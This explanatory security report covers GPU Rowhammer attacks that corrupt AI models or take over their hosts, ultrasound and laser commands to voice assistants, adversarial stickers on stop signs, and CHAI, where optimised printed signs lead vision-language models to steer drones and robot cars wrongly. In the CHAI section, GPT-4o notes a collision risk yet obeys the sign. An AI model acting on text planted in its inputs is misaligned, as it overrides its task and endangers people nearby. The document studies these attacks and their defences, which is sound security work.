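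In GDDRHammer and GeForge, the attackers then edited the page table to point at the computer's main memory. This works only if the *IOMMU*, a component that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach, is off. It is off by default in the BIOS, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on, as ThaiCERT warned in *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026). Saileshwar told The Hacker News (2026) that GPUBreach does this by exploiting memory-safety bugs in Nvidia's driver, and that it gives the attacker root privileges on the host.

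Unlike GPUHammer, these attacks don't require the attacker to share the GPU with the victim's model or get the model's weights stored in a weak memory cell. The attacker needs only an ordinary account on the machine, even if nobody else is using the GPU.

The possible harm is also much greater. An attacker with root access could replace a model, read what users send it or choose its answers, and would no longer depend on which weight is stored in a faulty memory cell. If the server controls a fleet of devices, the attacker could send commands to all of them. None of these papers describes an attack on such a fleet, but it would require only the ordinary administrative access the attacker would already have.

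ECC still stopped all three attacks, because they caused too few flips for two to fall close together. In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues caused far more flips. Earlier attackers had activated the rows beside their target no more often than the decoy rows used to overload the memory's defence. Reading those neighbouring rows repeatedly doesn't help by itself, because the GPU merges the repeated reads into one activation. The researchers avoided this by sending the repeats from separate groups of threads, each to a different part of the row. They also found that the defence acts only about once in every 72 refresh commands, so they could hammer hard for five intervals and use the sixth for decoys.

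| Attack | Flips per bank on an A6000 | What it achieved | Shown with IOMMU on | Shown with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2 | Ruined a model's accuracy | Not relevant | No |
| GeForge | 2.2 | Control of the host | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | Control of the host | Yes | No |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | Control of the host | No | No |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | Control of the host | Yes | Yes |

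With ECC off, an attacker using GPUHammer's pattern of reads needed almost 22 hours to take control of the GPU's memory on an A6000, with nearly all of that time spent looking for a suitable bit flip. GPUThor's pattern reduced the total to about a minute.

### What happens when error correction is on

The A6000 seems to protect every 16 bytes of data with one byte of error-correcting code, which can repair one flipped bit and detect two. When it detects two, the GPU shuts down every program running on it and needs a reset. Lin and colleagues could cause this about once an hour, so an attacker could use it to keep a server out of action. The card's owner might also be tempted to do it, because nine such errors in one bank, which took under 18 hours to cause, make the card eligible for a free replacement under Nvidia's returns policy.

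Programs can go on using the corrupted data for about ten milliseconds after the GPU detects the error, before the shutdown. The researchers worked out in advance where a corrupted page-table entry would point and put another page table there. They then needed less than a millisecond to change the record of their own program's privileges in main memory, and they kept root access after the GPU crashed. This version of the attack requires the IOMMU to be off and assumes that the attacker has already learned the record's address through a side channel.

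Three flips in the same 16 bytes are worse, because the code treats them as a single error, changes a fourth bit that was correct, and lets the program continue. The attacker then has time to use the GPUBreach method, which works with the IOMMU on. Triple flips are rare, though. In four banks with ECC on, the researchers found one triple flip and 94 errors of the kind that causes a shutdown, 26 of which were usable. Finding usable flips took about four days, and the attack took under two minutes.

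The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack gives root access on four card models with ECC enabled. Lin and colleagues caused flips on all four, but with ECC enabled they demonstrated root access only on their own A6000. They found no flips on a range of other GPUs, including the A10, the L4 and the A30, though they searched only one gigabyte on each. Different patterns might still work on those cards.

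Nvidia revised its advice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a network that shares computing capacity among research institutions, the company still recommends ECC but says it is not a complete defence. Nvidia also advises customers to turn on the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares their GPUs. A driver update can't fully fix the problem because the weakness is in the memory itself.

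The Toronto team built its takeover of the host on code that the GPUBreach researchers had already published. It plans to release the GPUThor code on 15 November. Specialists needed years of experience with Rowhammer to work out how Nvidia's memory behaves, but someone with an account on a vulnerable machine may soon be able to download much of their work.

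## Voice assistants commanded by sound, ultrasound and laser

A voice assistant can accept commands from anyone whose words reach its microphone, whereas an attacker needs an account on a shared GPU to flip bits in it. The assistant on a smart speaker or phone listens for a *wake word* and carries out the command that follows. Few early assistants checked who was speaking, and people have since found several ways to get a command to the microphone.

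### An advertisement that woke Google's speakers

In April 2017 Burger King released a television advertisement in which an actor spoke Google's wake phrase and asked about the Whopper, as Kell reported in *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* (2017). Phones and smart speakers around the United States responded by listing the burger's ingredients, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home*. Digiday, a trade publication, recalled an earlier San Diego broadcast that accidentally caused viewers' Amazon Echo speakers to try to order dollhouses.

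Burger King had to buy airtime, but it needed no technical skill or knowledge of any particular home. The same recording worked on every Google device within earshot of a television playing it.

Google soon stopped its speakers from responding to the advertisement, though they still answered when a person in the room asked the same question (Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017)). Google had apparently blocked only that recording, so new recordings could still trigger the speakers. According to the campaign's entry for the Cannes Lions advertising awards, Burger King had other versions ready, and they set the speakers off again.

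The stunt did little harm, and Roberts (2017), in *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home*, called it outrageous but not illegal. People nearby could hear the command, however, so anyone trying to open a garage door this way would want one that the people in the house couldn't hear.

### Ultrasound that a microphone turns into speech

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker can command a voice assistant with ultrasound, which is sound above about 20 kilohertz that people can't hear. Phones and speakers filter out these frequencies before they process speech, but the signal passes through the microphone and its amplifier first, and they distort it slightly. The attack uses this distortion to turn the ultrasound into a spoken command inside the device.

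An ideal microphone would produce a signal exactly proportional to the incoming sound $s_{\text{in}}$. A real one also adds a small amount of the sound's square:

$$s_{\text{out}} = A\,s_{\text{in}} + B\,s_{\text{in}}^2.$$

The attacker starts with a recorded command $m(t)$ and uses it to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, as AM radio does with a radio wave. If the tone has frequency $f_c$, the transmitted sound is

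$$s_{\text{in}} = (1 + m(t))\cos(2\pi f_c t).$$

Because $\cos^2\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos 2\theta)$, the squared term becomes

$$B\,s_{\text{in}}^2 = \tfrac{B}{2}(1+m(t))^2 + \tfrac{B}{2}(1+m(t))^2\cos(4\pi f_c t).$$

The second part lies around twice the ultrasonic frequency, so the filter removes it, along with the original ultrasound. The first part expands to $\tfrac{B}{2} + B\,m(t) + \tfrac{B}{2}m(t)^2$. Its middle term is the recorded command, now at ordinary speech frequencies, so it passes through the filter. The last term is distortion, which can make the words harder to recognise.

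Zhang and colleagues tested 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems with a signal generator, a power amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker. They counted a command as successful only if the system recognised every word. The table gives the greatest distances at which commands succeeded for some of the devices, in an office with ordinary background noise.

| Device | Waking the assistant | Giving a command once awake |
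|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| iPhone 4s | 110 cm | 175 cm |
| Apple Watch | 164 cm | 111 cm |
| Galaxy S6 Edge | 56 cm | 36 cm |
| ThinkPad T440p laptop | 8 cm | 58 cm |
| Nexus 5X | 11 cm | 6 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | 2 cm | Failed |

An attacker usually has to wake the assistant and then give it a command, so the shorter of the two distances is the practical limit. The maximum of 175 centimetres applies only to a phone whose assistant is already listening for a command.

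The attacker also needs to know the device's model. The iPhone 4s accepted commands carried on ultrasonic tones from 20 to 42 kilohertz, while the Nexus 5X responded at only one frequency, 30.7 kilohertz. Two iPhones of the same model gave similar results, so an attacker could buy one, find a frequency that works, and use that frequency against someone else's phone.

Success also depends on background noise. A command to put an Apple Watch into airplane mode worked in 100 per cent of attempts with office noise, 80 per cent with café noise and 30 per cent with street noise.

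A portable version added an amplifier, a small ultrasonic transmitter and a battery to a Samsung phone for less than three dollars. Its range was 27 centimetres, so an attacker would have to brush past the victim or leave the equipment on a nearby table. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a phone in a pocket could be a target, but they measured their ranges with the microphone facing the loudspeaker.

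Turning up the power doesn't help much, because the attacker's loudspeaker distorts sound too, and at high power it produces an audible version of the command. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a later system that reduced this leakage by splitting the signal among 61 loudspeakers. It reached 7.6 metres in open space, but walls and windows shorten the range.

### Laser light that a microphone treats as sound

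Sugawara and colleagues achieved a much longer range with light. They varied a laser's brightness to follow the waveform of a recorded command and aimed the beam at the small hole above a device's microphone. The microphone produced the same kind of signal as it would for speech, without any audible sound.

Light seems to produce a signal in a microphone in two ways, though a common explanation covers only one, the movement of the membrane that normally vibrates with sound. When researchers opened a microphone and lit its parts separately, the strongest signal came from the chip beside the membrane, where light creates an electric current. Covering the chip with opaque epoxy stopped that effect, but light on the membrane still produced a signal, probably by making it vibrate. Both effects may contribute in an intact device.

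The researchers tested 17 devices with four commands and required each command to work three times in a row. They first found the lowest laser power that worked at 30 centimetres, then measured the range in long corridors. A legal laser pointer in the United States can emit up to 5 milliwatts, but some that the researchers bought were far more powerful than labelled.

| Device | Lowest power needed | Range at 5 mW | Range at 60 mW |
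|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home | 0.5 mW | At least 110 m | At least 50 m |
| Echo Plus, first generation | 2.4 mW | At least 110 m | At least 50 m |
| Ecobee 4 thermostat | 1.7 mW | 70 m | At least 50 m |
| Google Home Mini | 16 mW | Not tested | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | 21 mW | Not tested | 10 m |
| Galaxy S9 | 60 mW | Not tested | 5 m |

Where the table says "at least", the researchers had run out of corridor. The 60-milliwatt tests used a shorter corridor for safety reasons.

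In the corridor tests, the microphones faced the laser, which makes the attack easier. For a more realistic test, the researchers put a Google Home upright on a fourth-floor windowsill and aimed a 5-milliwatt laser at it from a bell tower 75 metres away. The commands worked through a closed double-glazed window, even though wind shook the beam.

An attacker using a laser needs a clear view of the device. The light passes through glass and sometimes through a fabric cover, but a curtain or a wall can stop it. The attacker also has to hit the microphone's tiny opening, which the researchers did with a telephoto lens, a precision tripod head and a telescope. A moving phone would be much harder to hit than a speaker on a windowsill.

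Much of the equipment is cheap. The researchers built a version from laser pointers (18 dollars for three), a 300-dollar device to control the laser's current, a 30-dollar amplifier and a laptop. It worked at 15 metres, and at 110 metres with the telephoto lens, which is not included in these prices. A modified flashlight with a broad beam didn't have to be aimed nearly as carefully, but it reached only about 10 metres.

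A silent command can still attract attention because the speaker lights up and answers aloud. An attacker can first tell it to turn its volume down. An infrared laser would leave no visible spot on the device, though for safety the researchers tried this only at 30 centimetres. The speaker's lights would still show, and an attacker watching them through a telescope can see whether the command worked.

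### An Echo that gives itself commands

An attacker may not need a special transmitter, because a smart speaker's own loudspeaker can play commands to its microphone. In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) recorded commands with ordinary text-to-speech software and played them through an Amazon Echo Dot, which picked them up and carried them out.

An attacker can play the recordings over Bluetooth. Someone in the room can pair a phone with the Echo in about 25 seconds without a PIN, so a guest or repair worker could do it while the owner was elsewhere. After that one visit, the phone can reconnect on later days without being paired again. In tests in three households, the researchers reconnected and gave commands from outside, three to eight metres from the Echo and through one or two walls.

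In the other method, the attacker can be anywhere and publishes a malicious *skill*, a third-party voice app, that plays an internet radio station containing commands. One station can control many Echos, but each owner first has to open the skill, perhaps mistaking it for a legitimate one with a similar name. Esposito and colleagues measured success using Bluetooth instead, because developers could then create such radio skills only in the United States.

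The Echo lowers its volume when it detects the wake word, which made longer commands hard to recognise. The researchers found that one short command kept the volume from dropping during Bluetooth playback. After using it, they switched lights on or off in 14 of 15 attempts, changed a calendar in 8 of 9 and called the right phone number in 11 of 15. They completed all five attempted purchases, although Alexa chose the wrong product once.

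Everyone in the same room heard these commands, as did two-thirds of the participants in an adjacent room with the door closed, but nobody farther away did. Esposito and colleagues also tried hiding commands in songs as adversarial examples, but at best 2 per cent worked. An attacker would do better to use plain speech and wait until the house is empty or everyone is asleep.

The researchers could also make the Echo open a second skill that impersonated Alexa. The skill recorded all 41 of the participants' requests and fetched realistic answers from Amazon's service. Every participant noticed the delays but blamed a bug, and only one restarted the device. An attacker could use the same skill to ask for a PIN. Amazon rated the reported flaws medium severity and was preparing fixes in November 2021.

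### Recognising the owner's voice

A reliable check on who is speaking would have stopped the Burger King advertisement. In 2017, Siri already checked the speaker's voice and woke only if it resembled the owner's. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice, then tried 89 others, and 35 of them woke it. They also made a working wake phrase by joining sounds from unrelated words spoken in the voice Siri was trained on, so an attacker might not need a recording of the owner saying the phrase.

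Training on a synthetic voice may have made Siri easier to fool. Sugawara and colleagues instead trained four phones and tablets on a woman's voice. Using an online service with 18 English voices, they found one that could wake each device. Apple and Google checked only the wake phrase, so an attacker had to imitate the owner for about a second, and the phones then accepted the rest of the command in a man's voice.

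Voice recognition was off by default on smart speakers, and turning it on mainly personalised the answers. Google Home and Alexa speakers blocked purchases by an unfamiliar voice but let it unlock a door. Sugawara and colleagues suspected that the speakers blocked purchases because they couldn't determine whose account to charge.

Amazon had a reason not to rely on voice recognition for security. Esposito and colleagues note that researchers already knew several ways to fool it, but suggest that training it on more synthetic and replayed speech could make it stronger. Households also have a practical reason to object, because people expect a kitchen speaker to work for visitors and for someone with a cold.

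### Asking for a PIN

A PIN can protect a particular action whoever is speaking, but how well it does so depends on the manufacturer's implementation. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before the user had to go to the phone app. Google left PIN checks to the makers of connected devices, and Sugawara and colleagues found that August, a smart-lock company, allowed unlimited guesses. Their program spoke a new four-digit PIN every 13 seconds, so it could try all 10,000 in 36 hours and would find a random PIN in 18 hours on average.

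Other actions needed no PIN. An attacker could open a Google-connected garage door instead of trying the PIN-protected front door. The researchers also unlocked a Tesla by voice, without a PIN, through an unofficial service. Ford required a PIN to unlock a car or start its engine but didn't limit wrong guesses. An attacker who got past the PIN still couldn't drive away, because the engine stopped when the car left park.

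When Amazon first let Alexa unlock doors, it left the feature off by default and required users to say a PIN each time, according to Consumer Reports. Eufy's *How to unlock the Smart Lock R10 with Alexa* also tells users to speak a code, whether they use Alexa or Google. Anyone who overhears a spoken code can repeat it.

### Fixing the microphone

Ultrasound and laser attacks both exploit flaws in the microphone, so manufacturers can address them with better hardware. Zhang and colleagues recommend microphones that suppress ultrasound, like the one in the iPhone 6 Plus, which resisted their attack well. Sugawara and colleagues suggest blocking light with an opaque barrier that sound can travel around.

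Software can also check for signs of an attack. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish commands sent by ultrasound from ordinary recordings. It classified all 14 test recordings correctly, but the test was very small and every recording contained the same wake phrase.

A device with several microphones can compare what each one picks up. Ultrasound fades faster than audible sound, and a system called EarArray used this difference to detect inaudible commands with 99 per cent accuracy, according to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023). A single narrow laser beam should be even easier to spot because it reaches only one microphone. A wide beam that lights all the microphones at once might get past this check.

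None of these defences would have stopped Burger King's advertisement, in which an actor spoke at normal frequencies through an ordinary television, and they would not stop an Echo from giving itself commands. Esposito and colleagues suggest that the speaker check the audio it is about to play and ignore any wake word in it. This would solve the problem of self-issued commands, but the speaker would still respond to a television.

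### Strangers' voices and the new assistants

Google is replacing Google Assistant on home devices with Gemini for Home, which uses its Gemini language models. After a household switches, everyone in the home can use the new assistant, and its basic features include controlling smart devices (Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*).

Gemini for Home can recognise household members with Voice Match, but the feature is still mainly for personalisation, so a stranger can probably switch on the lights by voice. In August 2026, Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* explained that when guests ask for music, the assistant plays it through the account of the first person who set up Voice Match. Owners can also turn Voice Match off. According to Google's *Turn off Voice Match for your home or device*, their devices then continue to work but no longer give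 personalised help.

Google lets users restrict some features to recognised voices. A household manager can limit spoken searches of home camera footage this way, or open them to guests and children (Google). Android Central's *Google Home kicks off a Gemini-backed 'Voice Assistant' test for Android* reported that owners could also allow everyone to use experimental features or require Voice Match. Requiring a match for smart-home controls would block most broadcast commands, though someone with a recording of the owner's voice might still get through.

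Amazon sets stricter rules for cars. Its *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires any skill that unlocks a car to ask for the user's Alexa PIN, a one-time password, or a PIN of at least four digits managed by the carmaker. The first two options require the user to have set up voice recognition. Rules like this protect a car against an unfamiliar voice, but they don't cover lights or heating.

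Voice checks also cover only commands that arrive as sound, so they wouldn't stop one that Gemini reads in a calendar invitation.

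## Road signs altered with stickers and signs that give orders

A car that reads road signs has no equivalent of Voice Match. Its camera picks up whatever stands beside the road, and the software can't check who put it there. To mislead the car, an attacker needs to put something in the camera's view but doesn't have to touch the vehicle or join its network. None of the CVSS attack vectors describes this kind of access very well.

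Some researchers put stickers on genuine signs so that the software misread them, which at first required full knowledge of the model. Others put up signs with words that the software read correctly and then acted on. They didn't need the model's parameters, but they still had to find wording that worked.

### Computing stickers for a stop sign

By 2017 researchers could make a classifier mislabel an image file by changing many of its pixels very slightly. Changes that small may not work on a road sign, because a camera may fail to register them and a printer can't reproduce every colour. The attacker also can't alter the background behind a sign, and the sign's apparent size and angle change as the car approaches.

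Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built these difficulties into the calculation. They looked for the pattern $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big).$$

In the last term, $J$ measures how far the classifier $f_\theta$ is from giving the wrong label $y^*$ that the attacker wants, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this over many photographs $x_i$ of the sign. Some were real photographs from different distances and angles, and others were copies with the brightness or cropping changed by software. $T_i$ turns and scales the pattern to fit each photograph, so a single pattern has to work from every viewpoint.

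The other parts of the formula keep the pattern practical. The mask $M_x$ confines it to chosen patches of the sign, the first term keeps it small, and NPS, the "non-printability score", penalises colours that a printer can't produce. To choose the patches, the researchers first let the pattern cover the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it where the classifier was most sensitive. They then put sticker-shaped masks in those places and ran the calculation again. They made the stickers look like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs.

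This is a white-box attack because the calculation uses the classifier's parameters. Eykholt and colleagues built the two classifiers themselves, training one on American signs and the other on German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones. The table shows how often each attack made a classifier label a stop sign as the chosen speed limit.

| Alteration | Classifier | Still photographs | Frames from a moving car |
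|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers forming graffiti words | American | 66.67% | Not tested |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The still photographs covered 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances of 5 to 40 feet. For the moving tests, the researchers mounted a smartphone on a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 miles an hour. They classified every tenth frame. In comparison footage of an unaltered sign, the American classifier identified the sign correctly in every frame.

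The phone only recorded video, so the test did not involve any car's own software. The researchers also cropped each image by hand so that the sign was where the classifier expected it. When they cropped more loosely, the abstract stickers made the American classifier output the intended speed limit in an average of 70 per cent of images, and the German one in 60 per cent. The classifiers still misclassified the sign in 90 and 100 per cent of images respectively, and even an unintended wrong answer could be dangerous.

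Eykholt and colleagues left open whether the method would work without the model's parameters. They expected that an attacker could closely approximate a car's model by reverse engineering its systems. A stolen copy of the weights would help with this. Repeating the attack also takes some expertise. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) notes that the program for choosing the sticker positions isn't publicly available, so it reuses the positions already published for stop signs.

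The same calculation works on household objects. One sticker caused a standard image classifier to classify a microwave as a phone in 90 per cent of photographs, and another caused it to classify a coffee mug as a cash machine in 71.4 per cent.

### Why commercial cars are harder to fool

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes an attack on a commercial car by researchers who did not know the model behind its sign recognition. They computed small alterations to speed-limit signs, printed the altered signs and drove the car past them. The car consistently misread the signs in ordinary driving conditions. The researchers believed this was the first such attack on a commercial system.

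Later tests of published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems had much lower success rates overall than the academic results had suggested. One likely reason is *spatial memorisation*, a common feature of these systems. Once the system has recognised a sign, it stores the sign and its location, so a later misreading doesn't erase the earlier correct reading.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that stickers work in 84.8 per cent of frames, as in the moving test above, and that the car classifies ten frames as it approaches. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote among its frames, and in that case the stickers would nearly always win. A car that remembers any correct reading would miss the stop sign only if the stickers worked in all ten frames. If the frames were independent, the probability would be

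$$0.848^{10} \approx 0.19.$$

Successive frames are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different, but an attacker would still much prefer a system that takes a vote across frames to one that remembers earlier readings. The moment when the sign first becomes readable also matters, because a correct reading then can make the whole attack fail.

The same memory could help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, since the software might also remember a single false reading. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks of this type, in which the software mistakes a pattern for a genuine sign while people see nothing suspicious.

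An attacker who only wants cars to miss a stop sign can remove or cover it, which requires no model and also works on human drivers. Stickers are worthwhile only if the attacker wants people to still see a normal sign.

### Composing a sign for a model that can read

The classifiers in these tests sort images into fixed categories, such as "stop" or "speed limit 45", and have no category for a sentence. *Vision-language models* take both images and text and answer in words, so they can also read a sentence on a placard. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied how to write such a placard in *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI").

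The researchers attacked three systems. In the first, the model chooses the safer of two roofs for a drone that has to make an emergency landing. DriveLM, a research system for self-driving cars, sends the model pictures from six cameras and a series of questions about the scene to get an action such as braking or turning left. CloudTrack helps a drone find a particular vehicle from a description. Ordinary detection software picks out the cars, and the language model decides which matches.

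The attacker in this scenario can't touch or hack the vehicle and doesn't know the model's parameters. They can put up a poster, or a screen that they wipe afterwards to remove the evidence. They can also test as many images as they like on the same model beforehand, and they know the vehicle's task and its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that its developer gave the model. This is more than a passer-by would know, although Burbano and colleagues say that these instructions often appear in product documents and can also leak.

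The researchers then looked for the sign that worked in the most test images:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{I}\big(f(p,\,g(I_i;\pi)),\,y_i^t\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the sign's design (its wording and colours). The function $g$ pastes the sign into image $I_i$, and $f$ is the model's answer to that image and the system prompt $p$. The indicator $\mathcal{I}$ is 1 if the answer matches the attacker's target $y_i^t$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the successes. As with the stickers, one design has to work from many viewpoints. The attacker needs only the model's answers to calculate the score.

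To find wording, the researchers gave a second language model a summary of the vehicle's task, its system prompt and the attacker's aim, and asked for a short phrase. They pasted the phrase into the images in plain, high-contrast colours, recorded how often it worked, then gave the model the score and asked for a different phrase. They limited the list to ten phrases.

They then searched for the best combination of phrase and colours. A standard digital image allows $256^3$ colours, so ten phrases, each with one colour for the letters and another for the background, give about $2.8\times10^{15}$ possible signs. They tested a sample, identified which phrases and colours did best, drew the next sample mostly from similar designs, and repeated the process. This procedure, called the *cross-entropy method*, usually finds a good sign after testing only a small share of the possibilities, though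 it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

### Results in simulation and on driving photographs

Burbano and colleagues tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5, which anyone can download. The next table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted on images the researchers had not used to design the sign.

| System | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
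|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.38% | 21.88% | 52.22% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.00% | 15.00% | 66.50% |
| DriveLM | 2.08% | 81.92% | 33.08% | 51.25% |

The signs clearly worked on GPT-4o. The evidence for InternVL is weaker, especially with DriveLM, where the model gave the attacker's answer in a third of cases without any sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. All these results come from a little over a hundred images from a driving dataset and a simulator, and both models are now old.

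Some of the press figures don't match the paper. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) gave a success rate of 68.1 per cent for the drone landing, and The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* repeated it. The paper's current version gives 72.75 per cent on the images used in the design and 71.38 per cent, the figure in the table, on new ones. Both articles correctly reported 81.8 per cent for DriveLM. They also reported 95.5 per cent for CloudTrack. Burbano and colleagues mention that figure, but the averages in their results are no higher than 92.5 per cent.

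The researchers also ran the drone landing as a continuous simulated flight, in which the drone acted on the model's answers to choose between a clear roof and one covered with debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. When the researchers put a sign on the debris-covered roof and replayed the same flight path, the drone landed there in 92 per cent of runs. The 68.1 per cent that The Decoder gave as the starting point for a jump to this figure comes from a different test, which used photographs of two buildings from many angles. The continuous flight used one pair of roofs and one route.

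The attacks also worked in some smaller tests. Simulated rain on the images left the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o's drone landings almost unchanged, at 72 per cent. In one scene that already contained a real stop sign, GPT-4o followed the attacker's sign instead. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also made DriveLM turn towards pedestrians, so an attacker could choose a language that most people nearby don't read.

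### A printed sign and a small robot car

For the physical test, the team used a small robot car in the corridors of a university building. They parked a second robot in front of it, so the correct command was to stop. They printed their signs on paper and put them on the parked robot or beside the route. The table shows how often the model ordered the car to proceed, across photographs taken with the robots in different positions and lighting.

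| Position of the sign | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.28% | 17.40% |
| On the parked robot | 87.76% | 54.29% |
| Beside the route | 92.50% | 42.14% |

The signs still worked when printed and viewed through a real camera, including in poor light. But the test involved no full-size car or traffic, so The Decoder's headline about hijacking a self-driving car goes well beyond what the test showed.

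A written sign can steer a vehicle only if a model that understands language helps choose its manoeuvres. Burbano and colleagues tested research systems and a laboratory robot, and they don't establish which cars on the road use such a model. Drones may be at risk sooner. According to the paper, several commercial flight controllers already let users connect general-purpose models of the kind the researchers tested, so an owner could build a vulnerable drone from existing parts. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the professors who led the work, told UC Santa Cruz that he expects vision-language models to play a major role in future robots and vehicles.

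### How much skill a written sign still requires

The simplest version of the attack is to hold up a sign that tells the car to go, and it failed when the researchers tried it. DriveLM had stopped for pedestrians, and two plainly worded signs didn't change GPT-4o's decision. When the researchers changed the colours of one sign but kept its wording, the model told the car to go. Based on examples like these, The Decoder reported that simple text signs often get ignored.

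The fuller tests had more mixed results. Burbano and colleagues tested optimising only the colours or only the wording. When they optimised only the colours, they used wording from an earlier method or a phrase picked at random from their own list. When they optimised only the wording, they printed the phrases from their list in plain colours such as black and white. The DriveLM rows cover only attempts to make the car proceed.

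| System and model | Colours optimised | Wording optimised | Both optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, GPT-4o | 6.30% | 25.50% | 72.75% |
| Drone landing, InternVL | 26.00% | 58.75% | 66.43% |
| CloudTrack, GPT-4o | 0.00% | 86.54% | 92.00% |
| CloudTrack, InternVL | 40.52% | 84.85% | 92.50% |
| DriveLM, GPT-4o | 58.33% | 66.15% | 84.23% |
| DriveLM, InternVL | 43.13% | 50.62% | 55.21% |

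Wording mattered more than colour in every row. In four of the six, a plain sign with well-chosen words came within eight percentage points of the fully optimised one. The main exception is the drone landing with GPT-4o, and nobody knows why colour mattered so much there. Cardenas told UC Santa Cruz that his team was still trying to understand why these models answer differently at different times.

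So a person with a marker pen could often succeed if they had the right phrase. Finding it took repeated access to the target model, photographs of similar scenes and the system prompt, but the second language model did much of the creative work and the equipment was modest. The researchers paid for access to GPT-4o and ran InternVL on a desktop computer with a single A6000, the same card that the Toronto team had attacked. They have also published their code, so an attacker can run it instead of inventing the method, and may not need to run it if someone supplies a finished phrase.

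A copied sign may work less well against a different model or from a different camera view. For the robot car, the researchers designed separate signs for GPT-4o and InternVL. A drone-landing sign tailored to one view succeeded 84.35 per cent of the time on that view but only 48.44 per cent on new images. A sign designed to work on several views reached 71.38 per cent, so an attacker who doesn't know exactly where the camera will be is better off with the more general sign.

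Knowing the model's parameters would hardly have helped an attacker, because a sign the researchers optimised using InternVL's parameters did about as well as one they had found from the model's answers alone. They also tried a wordless computed pattern, similar in principle to the stickers, on the drone landing with a third model. A pattern that hid most of the roof worked in 10 per cent of cases. Enlarging it to cover 64 per cent of the whole image raised this to 40 per cent, but nobody could put up a pattern of that size unnoticed. These numbers can't be compared directly with the others because the third model was different, but they do suggest that a few well-chosen words can be more effective than a computed pattern against a model that reasons about a whole scene.

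### Misreading a sign and obeying one

In the robot-car test, GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the robot in front, quoted the sign accurately and included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision. The output was still an instruction to proceed, because the sign suggested that this was safe. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of mistake as wrongly treating text as a command. With the stickers, by contrast, the classifier did not recognise the stop sign.

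Better perception helps against stickers but may make attacks that use written signs more effective. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o followed their signs more reliably than InternVL on new images because it was better at recognising text.

Defences against stickers are meant to make the car read the sign correctly. A car can combine many frames or remember earlier readings, as commercial systems do. Highway authorities could also change the signs, as *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* proposes. These defences would not help against an attacker's placard that gives orders, because that attack works when the car reads the placard correctly.

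One defence against written signs is to filter text out of the images, but then the car can't read a stop sign either. In the 2026 conference slides for *CHAI*, the researchers also ask how a car could tell which signs are legitimate, given that some move. A car might check permanent signs against a map, but a road worker's hand-held sign won't be on it. Burbano and colleagues note that self-driving cars already struggle with road workers who use signs to direct traffic, so teaching the cars to ignore these workers would make the problem worse.

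Authentication, which the UC Santa Cruz paper lists as future work, has a similar limit. A household can set its smart speaker to accept instructions only from the people who live there, but a car on a public street has to respond to strangers, some of whom have the right to stop it.

Developers could instead train the model to ignore commands that appear in images. But two of the three simulated attacks used false statements rather than commands. The sign on the unsafe roof labeled it as safe, and the writing on the decoy car identified it as a police car. GPT-4o chose the roof with the sign because nothing on the empty one indicated that it was safe. A model trained to ignore commands could still accept a false statement, so it would also have to check the text against the rest of the scene.

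Burbano and colleagues conclude that the vehicle must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and its task. Leaving that judgement to the same model is risky, because GPT-4o identified the danger and proceeded anyway. A separate program can prevent some of the harm by checking or correcting an action before the machine carries it out. Liu and colleagues found that the 61 defences in their survey were concentrated at this stage. An emergency brake that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle and doesn't read signs could have stopped the robot car. It wouldn't have stopped the CloudTrack drone from following the wrong car, because every movement the drone made would have been safe.

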